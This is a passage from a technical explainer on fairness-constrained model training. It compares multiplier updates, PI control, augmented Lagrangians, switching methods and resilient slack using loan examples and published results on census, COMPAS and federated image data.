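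For an organization that cannot use a random rule, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of multipliers and keeping the single classifier with the preferred trade-off. With two groups and demographic parity, the grid has one dimension, and its test results were very close to those of the mixtures. With the four groups they formed from sex and race in the Adult dataset, the grid would need three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they considered too much computation. The grid also loses part of the benefit of a multiplier, because someone again has to compare a set of trained models with the target.

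### True rates for the multiplier

The reductions approach assumes a learner that can find the best classifier for any set of costs. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which needs a differentiable surrogate for the fairness gap. If the Lagrangian uses this surrogate, the multiplier limits the surrogate gap rather than the true one.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan noticed that only one half of the algorithm needs the surrogate. Updating θ requires a slope, which the true rate cannot provide, but updating λ requires only the value of the gap, which anyone can count. They therefore use a surrogate g̃ for the model and the true constraint g for the multiplier:

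the model minimizes λ₀ × error + λ₁ × g̃(θ)

the multipliers maximize λ₁ × g(θ)

Here g is the gap minus ε, and λ₀ and λ₁ are non-negative weights that sum to 1. The pair of functions is called the proxy-Lagrangian. The surrogate must never be smaller than the true constraint, so that lowering it far enough guarantees a gap of at most ε. Otherwise the method can fail. In the earlier example where the two groups had equal average scores but unequal approval rates, the surrogate was already zero, so a larger weight on it would change nothing.

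Because the two players now have different objectives, the multiplier needs a more elaborate update than the one above. The final mixture gives each saved model a probability in proportion to its λ₀. Models from rounds with a high weight on the constraint, usually because the limit was being broken, therefore count for less. The mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints, but the guarantee on its error is weaker because it compares the mixture only with models that satisfy the stricter surrogate constraints. For neural networks, both guarantees also assume a procedure that finds nearly the best model in each round, which gradient descent may not do.

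Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan tested the method on Adult with a linear classifier and a form of equal opportunity. For women, men, Black people and white people, the share of high earners that the classifier identified had to be at least 95% of the share it identified overall. They saved 100 models during each run and then reduced the mixture to three. On test data, the results for the two groups that fell short without constraints were:

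| Method | Models | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Surrogate for both, reduced | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| True rates for multiplier | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| True rates for multiplier, reduced | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

With the surrogate in both places, training overshot the requirement and the error rose by up to two percentage points. When the multiplier used true rates instead, the reduced mixture had the same error as the unconstrained classifier. It met the 95% limit on the training data but narrowly missed it on the test data, a common problem that a later section covers.

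The advantage was less clear in the longer study by Cotter and colleagues, which compared the methods on seven datasets, four of them from Google. Using true rates to update the multiplier generally gave better results on the training data. On test data, one method was often more accurate while the other came closer to the limits, and the researchers called the comparison inconclusive. They also found little evidence that the elaborate multiplier update was worth the added complexity, except on one task where it was both more accurate and closer to the limits. One of their two recommendations is to keep using the surrogate for the model and the true rates for the multiplier, but with the ordinary multiplier update, and to pick the best single model from the run.

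### When the last model is enough

Most engineers would rather deploy one model than a mixture, and the easiest one to take is the last iterate, the model as it stands when training stops. In the loan example, this would give the bank a three-in-four chance of a gap of zero and a one-in-four chance of a gap of 0.20.

Cotter and colleagues saw similar behaviour on COMPAS with a small neural network, whose error and constraint violations oscillated during training. With surrogates for both players, the last iterate had a larger violation on the training data than the unconstrained model (0.128 against 0.115). On test data its violation was slightly smaller (0.100 against 0.108), but its error was higher (32.3% against 31.1%). On a bank marketing dataset, the last iterate of the same method gave every customer the same prediction, which satisfies demographic parity but is useless for choosing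 whom to contact.

Saving models during training avoids much of this risk. Cotter and colleagues rank the saved models by error and, separately, by largest constraint violation, then choose the model whose worse rank of the two is best. They report that the last iterate was strictly worse on test data than the chosen model for four of the seven datasets and similar for the other three. The chosen model was never strictly worse than the reduced mixture when both came from the proxy-Lagrangian method. The guarantees apply to mixtures, but a single well-chosen model did about as well in these experiments.

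Elenter and colleagues explain when this should happen. The bank's run cycles because two very different models tie at λ = 0.5. On the curved frontier there are no ties. For λ up to 1, each multiplier has exactly one best gap, 0.20 − λ/5, and with ε = 0.05 and η = 1 the update becomes

λ ← 0.8λ + 0.15

The distance between λ and 0.75 shrinks by a fifth each round. After 20 updates the gap is 0.052, and the bank needs only the last model.

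Elenter and colleagues extend this reasoning to neural networks. A network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters, but common losses are convex in its predictions. If a model could represent every function in a broad enough class, the problem would be convex in those functions, and a strongly convex loss would give the Lagrangian a single minimizer. A real network can only approximate these functions. They prove that, under further conditions on smoothness and on how the constraints interact, any model that minimizes the Lagrangian at the best multiplier is close to the ideal solution in both error and constraint values. The bound tightens as the network approximates the class better, and loosens as the requirements get stricter and the multipliers grow.

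They tested this on COMPAS with a two-layer network of 64 nodes. Their constraints limited how much a prediction could change when only a defendant's recorded gender or race changed. Over 400 iterations with a dual step size of 2, the last iterate and a random mixture of saved models had similar accuracy and violations, and the unconstrained network was slightly more accurate. Giving the network more of the information in the data, which let it represent more functions, reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

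This is good evidence that the last iterate can be close to feasible, but that iterate may still violate a limit. In another of their plots, at least one constraint was violated on 85% of the iterations shown. Some violations may have been tiny, since the permitted change in the COMPAS test was only 0.001, but an organization with a strict limit would still need to check the final model. The theorem does not cover approval rates with a hard threshold, because these are not convex in the predictions. It fits a limit on average predicted probabilities better. If the multiplier oscillates, engineers can damp its updates or add a further penalty to form an augmented Lagrangian, which the next section explains.

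### A recent use in speech recognition

The basic update is still used with much larger models. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen2-Audio, a seven-billion-parameter language model that accepts speech, to recognize seven emotions in English, Japanese and German. The goal is for the model to work equally well for male and female speakers. The penalty is the square of the largest difference in average loss between male and female speakers within any one language.

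The weight on this penalty follows the gap on a development set, a part of the data that the model does not train on. It starts at zero, with ε = 0.02 and η = 0.5, and cannot exceed 10. As in the proxy-Lagrangian method, the quantity that moves the multiplier differs from the one the model minimizes. The reported gap averages the differences between men and women in four performance measures, in percentage points:

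| Weight | Speech only: accuracy | Speech only: gap | Speech and text: accuracy | Speech and text: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain fine-tuning) | 46.1% | 4.97 | 54.8% | 3.42 |
| Fixed at 1 | 37.9% | 3.74 | 45.8% | 2.94 |
| Fixed at 5 | 30.2% | 2.76 | 33.3% | 2.87 |
| Fixed at 10 | 28.8% | 2.47 | 31.0% | 2.52 |
| Adaptive | 54.3% | 4.34 | 58.7% | 3.53 |

The adaptive weight gave the highest accuracy in both settings but did little for fairness. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the average gap fell by 0.63 points with speech alone and rose by 0.11 points when the model also received a transcript. With speech alone, one component of the gap, the difference in true positive rates, fell from 11.3 to 6.4 points, while another, the difference in accuracy, rose from 3.1 to 4.4. The reductions of 0.1 and 1.4 points in the paper's abstract match a comparison with gpt4o-mini-audio, an OpenAI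 model not fine-tuned on this task. Every fixed weight produced a smaller gap than the adaptive one, but much lower accuracy.

The multiplier may have stayed small. If the development-set gap were 0.05, each update would add 0.015, and λ would need 67 updates to reach 1, the lowest fixed weight in the comparison. Pang and colleagues also report that, with speech alone, the results are identical to two decimal places whether or not they square the penalty. That would be surprising if the penalty had much influence on training, though the match could also be a copying error. But a nearly inactive penalty would not explain why accuracy rose by eight points. All the fine-tuning used a single random seed, so some of the gain may come from variation between runs.

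## Oscillating multipliers and how to damp them

On the curved frontier, the bank's multiplier settled smoothly because the bank found the best model for each λ before updating λ. With only a few training steps between updates, the gap responds late and the multiplier can overshoot.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

On the curved frontier with ε = 0.05, the correct multiplier is 0.75. Suppose that each training step moves the gap only a tenth of the way towards the best gap for the current λ, and that the dual step size is 0.5. After 12 steps λ is 0.74, almost the correct value, but the gap is still 0.13. Since the gap exceeds the limit, the update keeps raising λ, which peaks at 0.96 after 24 steps, when the gap first drops below 0.05. The excess weight then pushes the gap down to 0.027, where the bank loses about 1.9 percentage points more accuracy than its limit requires.

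The multiplier λ oscillates because it is a running total of past violations. A long period with the gap above the limit makes λ large, and λ shrinks only while the gap is below the limit. If λ then falls too far, the gap rises above the limit again and the cycle repeats.

### Adding a proportional term

Engineers solved a similar problem long ago in machines such as heating systems. A PI controller sets its output from the accumulated error (the integral term) and also from the current error (the proportional term). Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, adapt this idea in a method called νPI. It starts from the violation v and a running average of it, a:

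v_t = gap_t − ε

a_t = ν × a_{t−1} + (1 − ν) × v_t

λ_{t+1} = λ_0 + κ_p × a_t + κ_i × (v_0 + v_1 + … + v_t)

Subtracting the same formula for the previous step gives the update:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + κ_i × v_t + κ_p × (a_t − a_{t−1})

As before, a negative result becomes zero. Setting κ_p = 0 gives the basic update, with κ_i as the dual step size. The new term responds to whether the violation is rising or falling. For example, with ν = 0 (no averaging) and κ_i = κ_p = 1, if the violation falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the basic update still raises λ by 0.04, while νPI lowers it by 0.02. If the violation rises from 0.04 to 0.10, the basic update raises λ by 0.10 and νPI raises it by 0.16.

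In the loan example, with κ_i = 0.5 and ν = 0, the gap develops as follows:

| Step | κ_p = 0 | κ_p = 2 | κ_p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.127 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| 24 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.094 |
| 35 | 0.027 | 0.048 | 0.070 |
| 60 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.053 |

With κ_p = 2, the gap never falls below about 0.045. With κ_p = 5, it never falls below the limit but takes much longer to reach it, so a bank that stopped training at step 35 would have a gap of 0.070. Sohrabi and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they limited the size of an image classifier. Raising κ_p reduced the overshoot at first, but raising it further left the final network larger than the limit allowed. They suggest starting with a large κ_p and then trying several values of κ_i.

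### Why momentum makes it worse

Momentum is a standard way to speed up training. Each update repeats a fraction β of the previous one:

λ_{t+1} − λ_t = α × v_t + β × (λ_t − λ_{t−1})

Apart from the first steps, each move equals α/(1 − β) times a running average of the violations, with ν = β. The definition of that average also implies

a_t = v_t − β/(1 − β) × (a_t − a_{t−1})

so the move is

α/(1 − β) × v_t − αβ/(1 − β)² × (a_t − a_{t−1})

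This is νPI with a negative κ_p. For example, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, κ_i is 1 and κ_p is −9. The multiplier rises faster while the violation is shrinking and more slowly while it is growing, which is the opposite of damping. A negative β gives a positive κ_p, but it ties κ_p, κ_i and ν together, so it cannot produce many useful combinations of the three. Nesterov's variant of momentum never gives a positive κ_p.

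Sohrabi and colleagues tested this on a problem with a known answer. A linear classifier had to separate two species of iris with a safety margin around the boundary, which gave one constraint for each of 70 training flowers. They compared νPI with the basic update, positive and negative momentum, and Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts its step sizes. Only νPI reached the correct multipliers, and only when κ_p was at least about 1. Every method that did not diverge classified all the flowers correctly, so accuracy alone would not have shown which one found the correct multipliers.

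### The fairness experiment

In their fairness experiments, Sohrabi and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units on the Adult dataset. They formed ten groups from race and gender, and required each group's rate of positive predictions to equal the overall rate. They updated the multipliers once per pass through the training data, using rates computed on the whole training set, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

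Without constraints, the largest deviation from the overall rate was 20 percentage points. The basic update and νPI both reduced it to about 1.7 points. With ν = 0.99, νPI did so faster and reached 92.4% accuracy on the training data, compared with 89% for the basic update. Without averaging (ν = 0), the multipliers were unstable because the proportional term amplified the jumps in the measured rates.

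The accuracy gain may not fully carry over to new people. The unconstrained linear classifier that Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan trained on Adult had a test accuracy of 85.8%, so a network with 92.4% training accuracy may have partly memorized its training examples.

### Resetting the multiplier to zero

Gallego-Posada and others proposed a simpler remedy in 2022, called a dual restart. As soon as the model strictly satisfies a constraint, the algorithm sets that constraint's multiplier λ to zero. Zero is the best response in the game between model and multiplier, because any positive λ times a negative violation lowers the Lagrangian, which the multiplier is chosen to maximize.

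Restarts can work well when the constraint can be measured exactly during training. Sohrabi and colleagues trained an image classifier that could keep at most 30% of each constrained layer. The basic update removed too much, leaving the layers 5 to 28 percentage points below the limit, with 84.1% test accuracy. With restarts, no layer was more than 1.2 points over the limit, and accuracy was 85.3%. With νPI, the layers ranged from 1.7 points below the limit to 0.1 above it, and accuracy was 86.2%.

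Fairness gaps are harder to measure. Suppose the bank's true gap is 0.06, slightly above the 0.05 limit, and the bank estimates it from 50 applicants in each group, about half of them approved. In roughly a third of such samples, the estimate would fall below 0.05 by chance. Each time, a restart would erase the multiplier even though the true gap was still too high.

Restarts are unsafe even when measurements are exact. At the bank's solution the gap is exactly 0.05 and the correct multiplier is 0.75, so a rounding error or a brief dip below the limit would reset λ to the wrong value. In the iris problem, the flowers that determine the boundary are exactly at their limits, and restarts again failed to find the correct multipliers. A proportional term lowers λ gradually, so one misleading measurement does less damage.

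### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian, which dates from 1969, changes the function that the model minimizes. In the ordinary Lagrangian, λ stays fixed while the model moves. Suppose instead that the second player can reply to the current violation v with a new weight w, at a cost that grows with the distance from λ:

max over w ≥ 0 of [w × v − (w − λ)²/(2ρ)]

The best reply is w = max(0, λ + ρv). Putting it back into the formula and adding the error gives the augmented Lagrangian:

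error + λv + (ρ/2)v², if λ + ρv ≥ 0

error − λ²/(2ρ), otherwise

The augmented Lagrangian is the ordinary Lagrangian plus a penalty on the squared violation. Once the model meets the constraint by a wide enough margin, the constraint terms no longer push it to reduce the fairness gap.

This is enough to stop the endless cycle on the bank's straight frontier, because the squared term breaks the tie at λ = 0.5. With ρ = η = 1, and again finding the best model in each round, the run becomes:

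| Round | λ | Gap | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bank gets a single model with the gap it asked for, and does not need a random mixture.

### The same method in two forms

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, show that this method and PI control are closely related. When the model takes a gradient step on the augmented Lagrangian, the weight on the gap's slope is not λ but

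w_t = λ_t + ρ × v_t

Since λ_t = λ_{t−1} + η × v_t, this weight changes from one step to the next by

w_t − w_{t−1} = η × v_t + ρ × (v_t − v_{t−1})

This is the PI update with κ_i = η, κ_p = ρ and no averaging, so setting κ_p = 5 in the loan example corresponds to adding 2.5 × (gap − 0.05)² to the training objective.

With matching starting values, the two methods produce identical models at every step if the constraint is an equality, such as a gap of exactly 0.05. For a limit such as gap ≤ 0.05, their models can differ during training because the methods apply the rule against negative multipliers at different points in the calculation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, under standard conditions, both methods converge to the same solutions from nearby starting points.

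The result also explains how to choose κ_p. A larger value damps oscillations and makes more solutions reachable, but a very large one makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning the objective becomes much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows training. The right value depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien borrow the older method's rule of raising the coefficient whenever the violation is not shrinking fast enough. This rule reduced the overshoot on a problem with one variable.

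PI control and the augmented Lagrangian are equivalent only when the model takes one step per multiplier update. With several steps, PI control holds the weight fixed after the first, while the augmented Lagrangian keeps adjusting it to the current violation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in that case. Their theory does not cover the Adult experiment, because the network took many steps between multiplier updates.

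### Solving the cosine example

No fixed penalty coefficient solved the problem of minimizing cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, and the basic multiplier update also fails on it. Ramirez and colleagues found that, depending on ε, x either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at one end of its range.

For ε = 0.5, the Lagrangian at the correct multiplier has a maximum at the solution, x = π/6, with a second derivative of −1.15, so gradient descent moves away from it. The squared penalty adds ρ cos²x to the second derivative, or 0.75ρ at the solution. Once ρ exceeds about 1.54, the maximum becomes a minimum and gradient descent can settle there.

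Ramirez and colleagues used PI control with κ_p = 12, starting from x = 0.5 and a multiplier of zero. After 1,000 steps, x had reached the correct solution for every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. Damping finds the best single solution, but a random mixture of the two endpoints still has a lower average objective.

### The augmented Lagrangian on COMPAS

*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) extends these guarantees to learning from data. The ordinary method maximizes over λ after minimizing over the model, and for non-convex problems this order can give a different answer. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.87. Boero and colleagues prove that the augmented Lagrangian removes the difference under fairly mild conditions, such as continuous losses. The guarantee of Elenter and colleagues left an error that depended on how many functions the network could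 represent, and the new guarantee has no such error. However, it assumes that training nearly minimizes the augmented Lagrangian in each round, which nobody can ensure for a large network. The continuity condition also excludes approval rates computed with a hard threshold.

Their experiment used COMPAS and, like that of Elenter and colleagues, constrained how much a prediction could change with a defendant's recorded gender or race. The augmented Lagrangian produced smoother multipliers than the ordinary one with the same settings, especially for the constraints that were hardest to meet. Its last iterate was slightly more accurate on test data than the ordinary method's. Changing the recorded gender altered 1.5% of its predictions, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary method.

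A random mixture of models from the ordinary run did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian's last iterate, so the ordinary run had found good models on average but stopped at a bad moment. Elenter and colleagues had seen little difference between a random mixture and a last iterate. How much damping helps a deployed model may therefore depend on where in its cycle an undamped run stops.

### Switching between loss and constraint

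Switching subgradient methods don't use a multiplier, so they avoid its oscillations. At each step, the algorithm estimates the constraint violation from a batch of examples. If the estimate is below a small tolerance, the algorithm updates the model to lower the loss. Otherwise, it updates the model to lower the violation, using only the constraint. A subgradient is a substitute for the slope at points where a function has a kink, as many neural networks do.

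The relative frequency of the two kinds of step still acts as a weight on the constraint. On the bank's curved frontier, where the correct multiplier is 0.75, a run with equal step sizes would stay near the solution by taking about three constraint steps for every four loss steps. Changing the ratio of the step sizes changes these frequencies. The version that Huang and Lin analysed in 2023 picks the final model at random from those saved during the run. A noisy estimate can trigger the wrong kind of step, but it cannot erase accumulated information as a dual restart does.

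### A comparison on census data

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová et al., 2025) compared several of these methods on the American Community Survey income task, which involves predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000.

Their first experiment used 17,917 people in Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white. About 31% of the white group and 21% of the non-white group earned more than the threshold. Kliachkin and colleagues removed race from the inputs, trained a small neural network on 80% of the people, and kept 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. The constraint allowed the average loss of the two groups to differ by at most 0.005. They ran six methods ten times each:

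- **SGD**, or stochastic gradient descent, is ordinary training without a fairness requirement.
- **SGD with Fairret** adds a fixed penalty on the difference in accuracy between groups, from a software library of that name.
- **ALM** is the augmented Lagrangian method.
- **SSL-ALM** adds a smoothing term that keeps the model's parameters close to a running average of their past values.
- **Stochastic Ghost** solves a small optimization problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss while respecting an approximation of the constraint.
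- **Switching subgradient** alternates between loss and constraint as described above.

They measured three kinds of fairness. The parity measure is the average distance of the groups' positive rates from their mean, which for two groups is half the demographic parity gap. Separation does the same for true and false positive rates. Sufficiency compares how often people with the same prediction really earn more than $50,000. Lower is better for every number in these test results:

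| Method | Parity | Separation | Sufficiency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.209 |
| SGD with Fairret | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.211 |
| ALM | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.244 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.223 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.239 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 | 0.212 |

SSL-ALM improved all three fairness measures over plain SGD, but its error was 1.4 percentage points higher. That increase is smaller than the standard deviation of SGD's error across runs, 1.9 points. The fairness gain was also modest, with the demographic parity gap falling from about 0.20 to 0.17.

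ALM cut the parity gap to about 0.12, but its error rose by 3.5 points and its sufficiency measure more than tripled. On the training data, the same models had a sufficiency measure of 0.057, slightly better than SGD's. Kliachkin and colleagues do not explain the jump, which does not fit their statement that the training results carry over to the test data. No other method shows such a jump, so it could be an error in the table.

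The switching method met the constraint best on the training data, but on test data its parity and separation measures were slightly worse than SGD's. The constraint limits differences in loss, and a model can meet it by making similarly uncertain predictions for everyone. The switching method's predictions clustered around the middle of the range, and its loss on the tuning data was 0.567, compared with 0.406 for SGD and about 0.7 for an untrained network.

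### How much tuning each method needed

The fixed penalty was sensitive to its coefficient. In the Oklahoma tuning runs, a coefficient of 2 gave a loss of 0.421 and a constraint violation of 0.012. Raising it to 3 reduced the violation to 0.004 but increased the loss to 0.539, and at 4 the loss reached 0.676, almost that of an untrained network. Across twelve settings of the two augmented Lagrangian methods, the loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46, but the violation varied more, from 0.007 to 0.028, so these methods needed tuning too. For the switching method, Kliachkin and colleagues found no setting that achieved both a competitive loss and a small violation.

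The second experiment divided people in Virginia into five groups by marital status. Each group's average loss had to stay within 0.05 of the mean across groups. Plain SGD broke this limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. SGD with a fixed penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually broke the one for divorced people on the test data. SSL-ALM, Stochastic Ghost and the switching method mostly stayed within the limits.

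The tuning runs for Virginia again show how much the coefficient matters:

| Penalty coefficient | Loss | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |

All four settings of SSL-ALM had an average violation that rounded to zero, with losses between 0.530 and 0.542. This supports the argument that constrained methods are easier to tune, but not that they find better models. With a coefficient of 0.4, the penalty method had almost no violation and a lower loss than any SSL-ALM setting. Finding that coefficient required testing only four values.

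Kliachkin and colleagues also reviewed the theory and found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for their general problem, which combines inequality constraints, estimates from random batches, and networks that are neither convex nor smooth. The proofs for SSL-ALM assume linear constraints, and those for Stochastic Ghost assume smooth functions. The switching method's proofs allow kinks but require weak convexity, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic term would make the functions convex. Neural networks need not satisfy any of these assumptions.

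## Changing the permitted gap as training proceeds

The methods so far adjust the weight on the gap to reach a fixed limit. Researchers also use "adaptive" for methods that change the limit itself. If the bank sets ε = 0.05 and its multiplier rises from 0 to 0.75, it still aims for a gap of 0.05. If the limit changes during training, the bank may end up with a gap of 0.10 that nobody chose beforehand.

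### Requirements that no model can meet

One reason to move a limit is that it may be infeasible. A limit on the demographic parity gap alone never is, because a bank that refuses everyone has no gap. Trouble starts when the bank adds a second requirement. Suppose it wants a gap of at most 0.05 and also at least 95% accuracy. Every possible decision rule for its two equal groups satisfies

error + 0.5 × gap ≥ 0.10

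but a model that met both requirements would bring this sum down to 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

If each requirement has its own multiplier, λ₁ for the gap and λ₂ for the error, the sum λ₂ + 0.5λ₁ grows by at least 0.025η at every update, whatever model the bank trains. With η = 1, the sum reaches at least 25 after 1,000 updates and keeps growing. A multiplier that never stops growing is the usual sign of an infeasible constraint.

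A multiplier can also become huge when the requirement is feasible but badly expressed, so the symptom can mislead. If the bank limits the square of the gap instead of the gap, the multiplier on its straight frontier is 0.25 divided by the gap. That is 5 at a gap of 0.05 and 25 at 0.01, and it grows without bound as the limit approaches zero, even though a model with no gap exists. Barthakur and Chamon (2025) prove a similar result for systems of linear equations in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*. A single limit on the total squared violation needs an ever larger multiplier as the limit shrinks, while separate equality constraints have finite multipliers.

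### Prescribing a rate of 90%

Barthakur and Chamon also test a fairness target that is feasible but extreme. They trained logistic regression on COMPAS data for 6,172 defendants, grouped by race, using ten random train-test splits. Their constraints are equalities, so multipliers can be negative and the update does not clip them at zero.

Barthakur and Chamon first required each group's rate of positive predictions to equal the overall rate. This gave the smallest differences between groups, but allowing a gap of up to 0.0001 in either direction gave nearly the same differences and multipliers. Allowing a gap of up to 0.01 left noticeably larger differences. They regard the equality as a way to avoid choosing a tolerance, though setting the tolerance to zero is also a choice.

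Next they set a target for the rate itself. With a target of 0.5 for every group, test accuracy matched that of the parity model, and training settled after about 400 epochs (passes through the data). With a target of 0.9, training ran for more than ten times as many epochs without meeting the stopping rule, and the resulting classifier gave everyone the same answer. Barthakur and Chamon point out that only about 46% of the defendants have a positive label, so a rate of 90% conflicts strongly with accuracy.

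That makes the target feasible, but only with a large loss of accuracy. A classifier with perfect information could label 90% of each group positive and still be right about 56% of defendants. The surrogate may have contributed to the failure. Training replaced each decision with a sigmoid of 8 × (score − 0.5). If every defendant scores 0.775, the surrogate rate is 90%, which meets the target, but the true rate is 100% because every score is above the threshold of 0.5.

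### Slack at a price

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training loosen a limit but charge for it. They add a slack u to the permitted gap and a cost h(u) to the objective:

minimize error + h(u) subject to gap ≤ ε + u, with u ≥ 0

The cost is zero when there is no slack, and it is convex, so each further unit of slack costs at least as much as the one before. The Lagrangian is

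error + h(u) + λ × (gap − ε − u)

Setting its slope in u to zero gives h′(u) = λ. Since λ is the accuracy gained per unit of loosening, training loosens the limit until the next unit costs as much as it gains. With h(u) = (β/2)u², the marginal cost is βu, so

u = λ/β

On the bank's straight frontier with ε = 0.05, λ is 0.5. If β = 10, the slack is 0.05, so the gap widens to 0.10 and accuracy rises from 92.5% to 95%. Another 0.01 of slack would lower the error by 0.005 but raise the penalty on slack by 0.0055.

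| β | Slack | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 93% |

At β = 2 the formula gives a slack of 0.25, but slack beyond 0.15 does not improve accuracy, because the most accurate model has a gap of 0.20. A low enough β therefore removes the limit.

On the curved frontier, loosening the limit also lowers the multiplier, because the first steps away from a strict limit gain the most accuracy. With β = 10, λ falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and the slack is again 0.05. If closing the gap reduced accuracy by twice as much, the slack would grow to 0.075 and the gap to 0.125. With a fixed penalty coefficient that originally gave a gap of 0.10, the gap would grow to 0.15. The final gap therefore depends less on the shape of the frontier than it does with an ordinary penalty, but β alone still does not determine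 it.

During training, the algorithm takes some gradient steps on the model and then updates the other two quantities:

u ← max(0, u − η_u × (βu − λ))

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (gap − ε − u))

Here η_u is the step size for the slack. If the algorithm instead sets u to λ/β each time, the second line becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − η/β) × λ + η × (gap − ε))

Each update now shrinks λ by a fixed fraction before adding the new violation. If η is no larger than β, a multiplier that starts at zero cannot exceed β times the largest violation, so it no longer grows without limit. If the bank that wanted both a gap of 0.05 and 95% accuracy has no other objective and gives both slacks the same penalty weight, the compromise with the smallest total penalty is a gap of 0.06 with 93% accuracy. With β = 10, the multipliers are 0.1 for the gap and 0.2 for the error.

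This method is closer to a fixed penalty than it looks. For any given model, the cheapest sufficient slack is the amount by which its gap exceeds ε. Substituting that amount turns the problem into

error + (β/2) × max(0, gap − ε)²

which is a penalty with a fixed coefficient on the squared excess. Hounie and colleagues note that a linear cost likewise amounts to a fixed penalty when the constraint is not met with room to spare. The multiplier is still useful in practice, because it avoids the full pass through the data that such penalties need at every step.

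Hounie and colleagues prove that cost and gain balance at some slack if the lowest achievable loss is a convex function of the slack, and at only one if h is also strictly convex. If the lowest achievable loss is not convex, there can be several balance points. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5 and β = 10, cost and gain balance at slacks of about 0.07 and 0.48, but only the smaller one is a minimum.

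Slack can also correct for sampling error. Hounie and colleagues constructed an example with four candidate models in which the best permitted model sits exactly on its limits. In almost any random sample, this model appears to break one of them, so strict training rejects it. A little slack makes it eligible again, but too much admits a model that actually breaks a limit. With the quadratic cost, training selects the right model with high probability as the sample grows.

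### Clients instead of demographic groups

Hounie and colleagues tested the method in federated learning, where many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train a shared model without pooling their raw data. They removed 80% or 90% of the training images in three of the ten classes, then divided the remaining images among 100 clients. Each client's loss could exceed the average by at most 0.1, plus whatever slack the client received. Clients with more images from the rare classes received more slack, because their limits were harder to meet.

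The test results below compare strict limits with the resilient version. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst clients, in percentage points.

| Images, share of rare classes kept | Mean accuracy, strict | Mean accuracy, resilient | Spread, strict | Spread, resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 28.6 | 50.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 28.6 | 45.8 |
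| CIFAR-10, 10% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 35.8 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 32.0 | 41.1 |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but its spread grew in every setting. Hounie and colleagues also ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those with equal rank. Between 77% and 94% of the ranks improved. The largest gains were between 1.5 and 4.8 points, and the largest losses were between 9.1 and 23.3 points. They describe this as sacrificing outliers for the majority. But they report that, when measured by loss instead of accuracy, strict limits led to larger violations on test data for some outlying clients.

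The form of the penalty also affected which classes lost accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with 10% of the rare classes, penalizing only the largest slack cut the spread from 50.6 points to 28.1, and average accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.7%.

The experiments show that the algorithm gives more slack where a requirement is harder to meet, but none of these clients is a demographic group, and no limit concerned approval or error rates by sex or race. If the same pattern held for demographic groups, the group the model served worst could receive the weakest protection. That group need not be the smallest. In the earlier version of the loan example with 900 applicants in A and 100 in B, closing the gap lowers overall accuracy only slightly, so λ is only 0.1 and, with β = 10, the slack is 0.01.

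The comparison also does not show how much the adaptation itself contributes. With a single constraint, a resilient run that ends at a gap of 0.10 has the same solution as a run with ε = 0.10 from the start, so adaptation helps only by finding that level. With 100 constraints, the algorithm can also distribute the slack unevenly, which a common limit does not allow. Measuring that benefit would require comparing the resilient model with one whose common limit is looser by a similar amount. In the accuracy comparison above, both methods started from a limit of 0.1, but only the resilient method could loosen it.

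### Slack for individual examples

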